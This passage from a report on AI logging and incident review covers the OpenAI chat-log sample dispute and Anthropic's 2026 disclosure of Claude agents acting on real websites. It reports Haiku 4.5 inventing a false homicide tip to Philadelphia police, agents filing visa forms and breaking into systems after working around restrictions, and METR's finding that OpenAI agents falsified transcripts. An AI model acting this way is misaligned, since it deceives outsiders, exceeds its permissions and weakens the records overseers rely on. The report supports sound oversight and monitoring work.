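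The newspapers say this happened with the ChatGPT sample. According to their brief, OpenAI had to replace over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs after the May order, and of compressing tens of billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

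The replacements matter because OpenAI now uses the sample in its own defence. In October 2026 it told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million. Suppose the roughly 1.73 million missing conversations had contained copying ten times as often as the rest. The expected total would then have been

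18.27 × 1.2 + 1.73 × 12 ≈ 43

The replacements alone are therefore unlikely to hide copying on a large scale. Chats that disappeared before anyone drew the sample are a bigger uncertainty, because the sample contains no trace of them. The figure of 24 also excludes close paraphrases. In November 2026, the case was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

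### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention contract, a provider processes each prompt and returns the answer without storing either. The May 2025 order did not affect OpenAI's customers on these terms because OpenAI had nothing to preserve. The lack of records also makes failures harder to investigate. If such a customer receives a stranger's text, the provider cannot look up what its model produced, and nobody can replay the request unless the customer kept a copy.

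A customer that keeps copies takes on the risk the provider has avoided. A small company may well protect its logs less carefully than a large AI provider does, so it needs the same access controls and deletion dates.

A contract can ban the provider from storing text and still allow other records. The provider could keep the request identifier, the model version, the server and a keyed hash of each prompt and answer. If the customer produced its own copy of an answer, the provider could hash that copy and check whether it matched what the model had sent. The provider could not use the hash to recover an answer that the customer had lost.

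### Recording who reads the log

Any store of full conversations should also have a record of who opened it. For each search, the ferry company could log the employee, the time, the reason, the search terms and the conversations returned. An employee who looked up a neighbour's travel plans would then leave evidence, though the record would not stop the search.

This takes an investigator some time but loses no evidence about the original fault. The access record can reveal the investigation, since repeated searches for clerk-27 suggest that someone suspects clerk-27. The company should therefore limit who can see that record. It should also store the record on a different system from the conversations, because anyone who found DeepSeek's open database could have erased traces kept inside it.

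## Records read too late: Claude's unintended actions on real websites, 2026

Full conversation logs take effort to protect, and they are of little use if nobody reads them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken actions on real websites that the company never intended, in tests and in internal use. Anthropic had held a record of at least one of these actions for about two months before anyone noticed it. The model's own conduct was part of this failure, whereas in most of the earlier cases the surrounding software was at fault.

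### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

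The cases came out of a review of model activity that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and a false homicide tip. Anthropic presents its cases as examples, so they don't show how often Claude does such things.

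Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It also considered them much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. The two best-documented cases support the first judgement, because the police website marked the tip as spam and nobody had processed the visa applications when Anthropic found them. But this was partly luck, since a detective could have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness if the tip had got past the spam filter. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's judgement of cases where it does not name the organisation affected.

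### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. It reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message from Anthropic's report. Haiku began the message with "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had made up the sighting, and the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

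The test's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions. According to Anthropic, they "did not rule out form submissions".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Haiku sent it. That puts the discovery after 18 September.

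| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A Claude agent files one visa application on the State Department's website |
| 18 July | Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip |
| August | Claude agents file 19 more visa applications |
| After 18 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police object to the delay |

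The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The full delay was 81 days, and nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for at least 62 of them.

### Recording, reviewing and reporting

An unwanted action can escape attention because the software never records it, because nobody looks at the record, or because someone sees it and doesn't tell the people affected. An investigator can often tell these failures apart by comparing dates and checking an outside record.

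| Failure | Evidence that would reveal it | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the action | An outside record lists an action missing from the company's log | Anthropic could quote the tip, so it had a record |
| Nobody looked at the record | A long gap between the action and its discovery | At least 62 days |
| Nobody reported what they saw | A long gap between discovery and notice | At most 19 days |

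The tip belongs mainly in the second row. Nineteen days would still be slow, since the police needed only a short warning to find the tip in their own records. But no exact date of discovery has been published, so the actual gap may have been much shorter.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The complaint is fair, but a stricter reporting deadline would have brought the report forward by 19 days at most. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the White House's AI task force responded to the October cases by demanding that companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, which it called "not optional". If such a duty begins only when a company discovers the behaviour, it gives the company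 no reason to look sooner. A deadline for reviewing certain records would address this directly.

Earlier review might also have prevented some of the later cases. If someone had spotted the visa application in May, Anthropic could have blocked form submissions before the July tip and the 19 applications in August.

### Why the records are hard to read

The main difficulty is the number of transcripts, which are stored records of individual runs, including the model's instructions, text and tool calls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search uncovered three break-ins, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, but it missed a group of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found that group in August while collecting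 material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. At two minutes per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 150 years to read the 9.2 million.

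Anthropic published that result on 9 September, before it discovered the tip. A scan for break-ins could easily miss a false tip, because sending one involves no break-in. The result also depends on how well Claude judged the transcripts.

Reading a random sample would not help much with events this rare. Suppose 20 out of a million transcripts contain a form that the model should not have sent. The chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 1,000 is

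1 − (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

It would be more efficient for the testing software to list every action that sends something to an outside website, along with the destination. Haiku's submission would then have appeared on 18 July, next to the address of a police website. A reviewer could have found it without reading a million transcripts, although the list would need to be short enough for someone to check every day.

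METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unsanctioned message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. Having both sources helped because agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in its four break-ins. METR still lacked records of some of the agents' activity and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

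### The model's choice and the live website

Anthropic trained the model and ran the test, so it is responsible for both. Separating the model's contribution from the test's is still useful because the two need different repairs.

The tip could reach the police because the test used real web pages, and Haiku was able to submit forms on them and was not forbidden to. If the test had used a saved copy of the website, Haiku could have written the same message without any police department receiving it.

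But the environment does not explain why Haiku wrote a false witness statement. Haiku could have chosen a harmless task, such as looking up the date of a case. A careful person with the same instructions would probably have realised that a made-up tip could damage a murder investigation, and the ban on destructive submissions arguably covered such a tip. The missing rule about forms was a real gap, though it is hard to list every harmful thing a model might do on a random website.

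Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The visa applications seem to fit, since Cross reports that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. The tip fits less well, because no published account mentions an obstacle that Haiku had to get around. Training Claude to stop when it is blocked may therefore do little to prevent another invented tip. Preventing one would require training Claude not to deceive people outside the task, even when the task is only an example.

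Anthropic also came to place more weight on the model's conduct when assessing the earlier break-ins. Claude's instructions in those tests had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", in a statement quoted by Paubox, an email security company. By September it was calling Claude's actions misaligned, meaning that they departed from what its developers intended, although it stressed that Claude had stayed focused on the exercises.

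Part of the evidence came from a variation on the replay test described earlier for separating model faults from infrastructure faults. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were not simulated. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. If the misleading instructions had been the only cause, the edits should have stopped it. This is good evidence that the model contributed to that incident, but it comes from one transcript and a different model, so it is weak evidence about Haiku.

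A similar experiment for the Philadelphia case would take little work. Anthropic could give Haiku and several other models a saved copy of the page, with and without a rule against submitting forms, and count how often each one invents a tip. If only Haiku did so, the more likely cause would be its training, but if most models did, it would be the design of the task.

A British test shows that correcting a misconfiguration is not always enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Mythos 5's hacking abilities. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access gave the model the opportunity, but the model still went beyond what the test allowed. The institute no longer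 enables access as standard in such tests.

### Why Anthropic suspended live access

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. It is also changing Claude's training. Сизов reports that the company does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

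Suspending access is a sensible first step because it works regardless of what the model does. Better training can only make bad actions less likely, and a longer list of forbidden actions could have another gap like the one for forms. Faster monitoring would help someone notice a false tip sooner, but it would not recall a tip that had already reached the police, so a monitor has to act before the model submits the form to prevent the harm.

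Anthropic already had a monitor of that kind for some behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Haiku was supposed to use live web pages, so this classifier might not have stopped the tip even if Anthropic had installed it by July. A monitor for authorised browsing also has to check what the model is about to send.

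The suspension makes testing less realistic, because saved pages don't show as well how a model uses the web. Practice websites can also break, as they reportedly did before the visa applications. When that happens, the testing software should end the run so that the model can't turn to a live site.

The suspension also covers only evaluations, while some of the reported actions occurred during Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Companies that use agents for real work often need live access too. If the ferry company let its assistant book berths through a port authority's website, it could let the assistant read the site freely but require a clerk to approve each form before the assistant submits it. The audit record should hold the exact text the clerk approved and the text the assistant sent. Each submission could also include a contact address and the trace identifier, so the port authority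 could report a false booking the same day.
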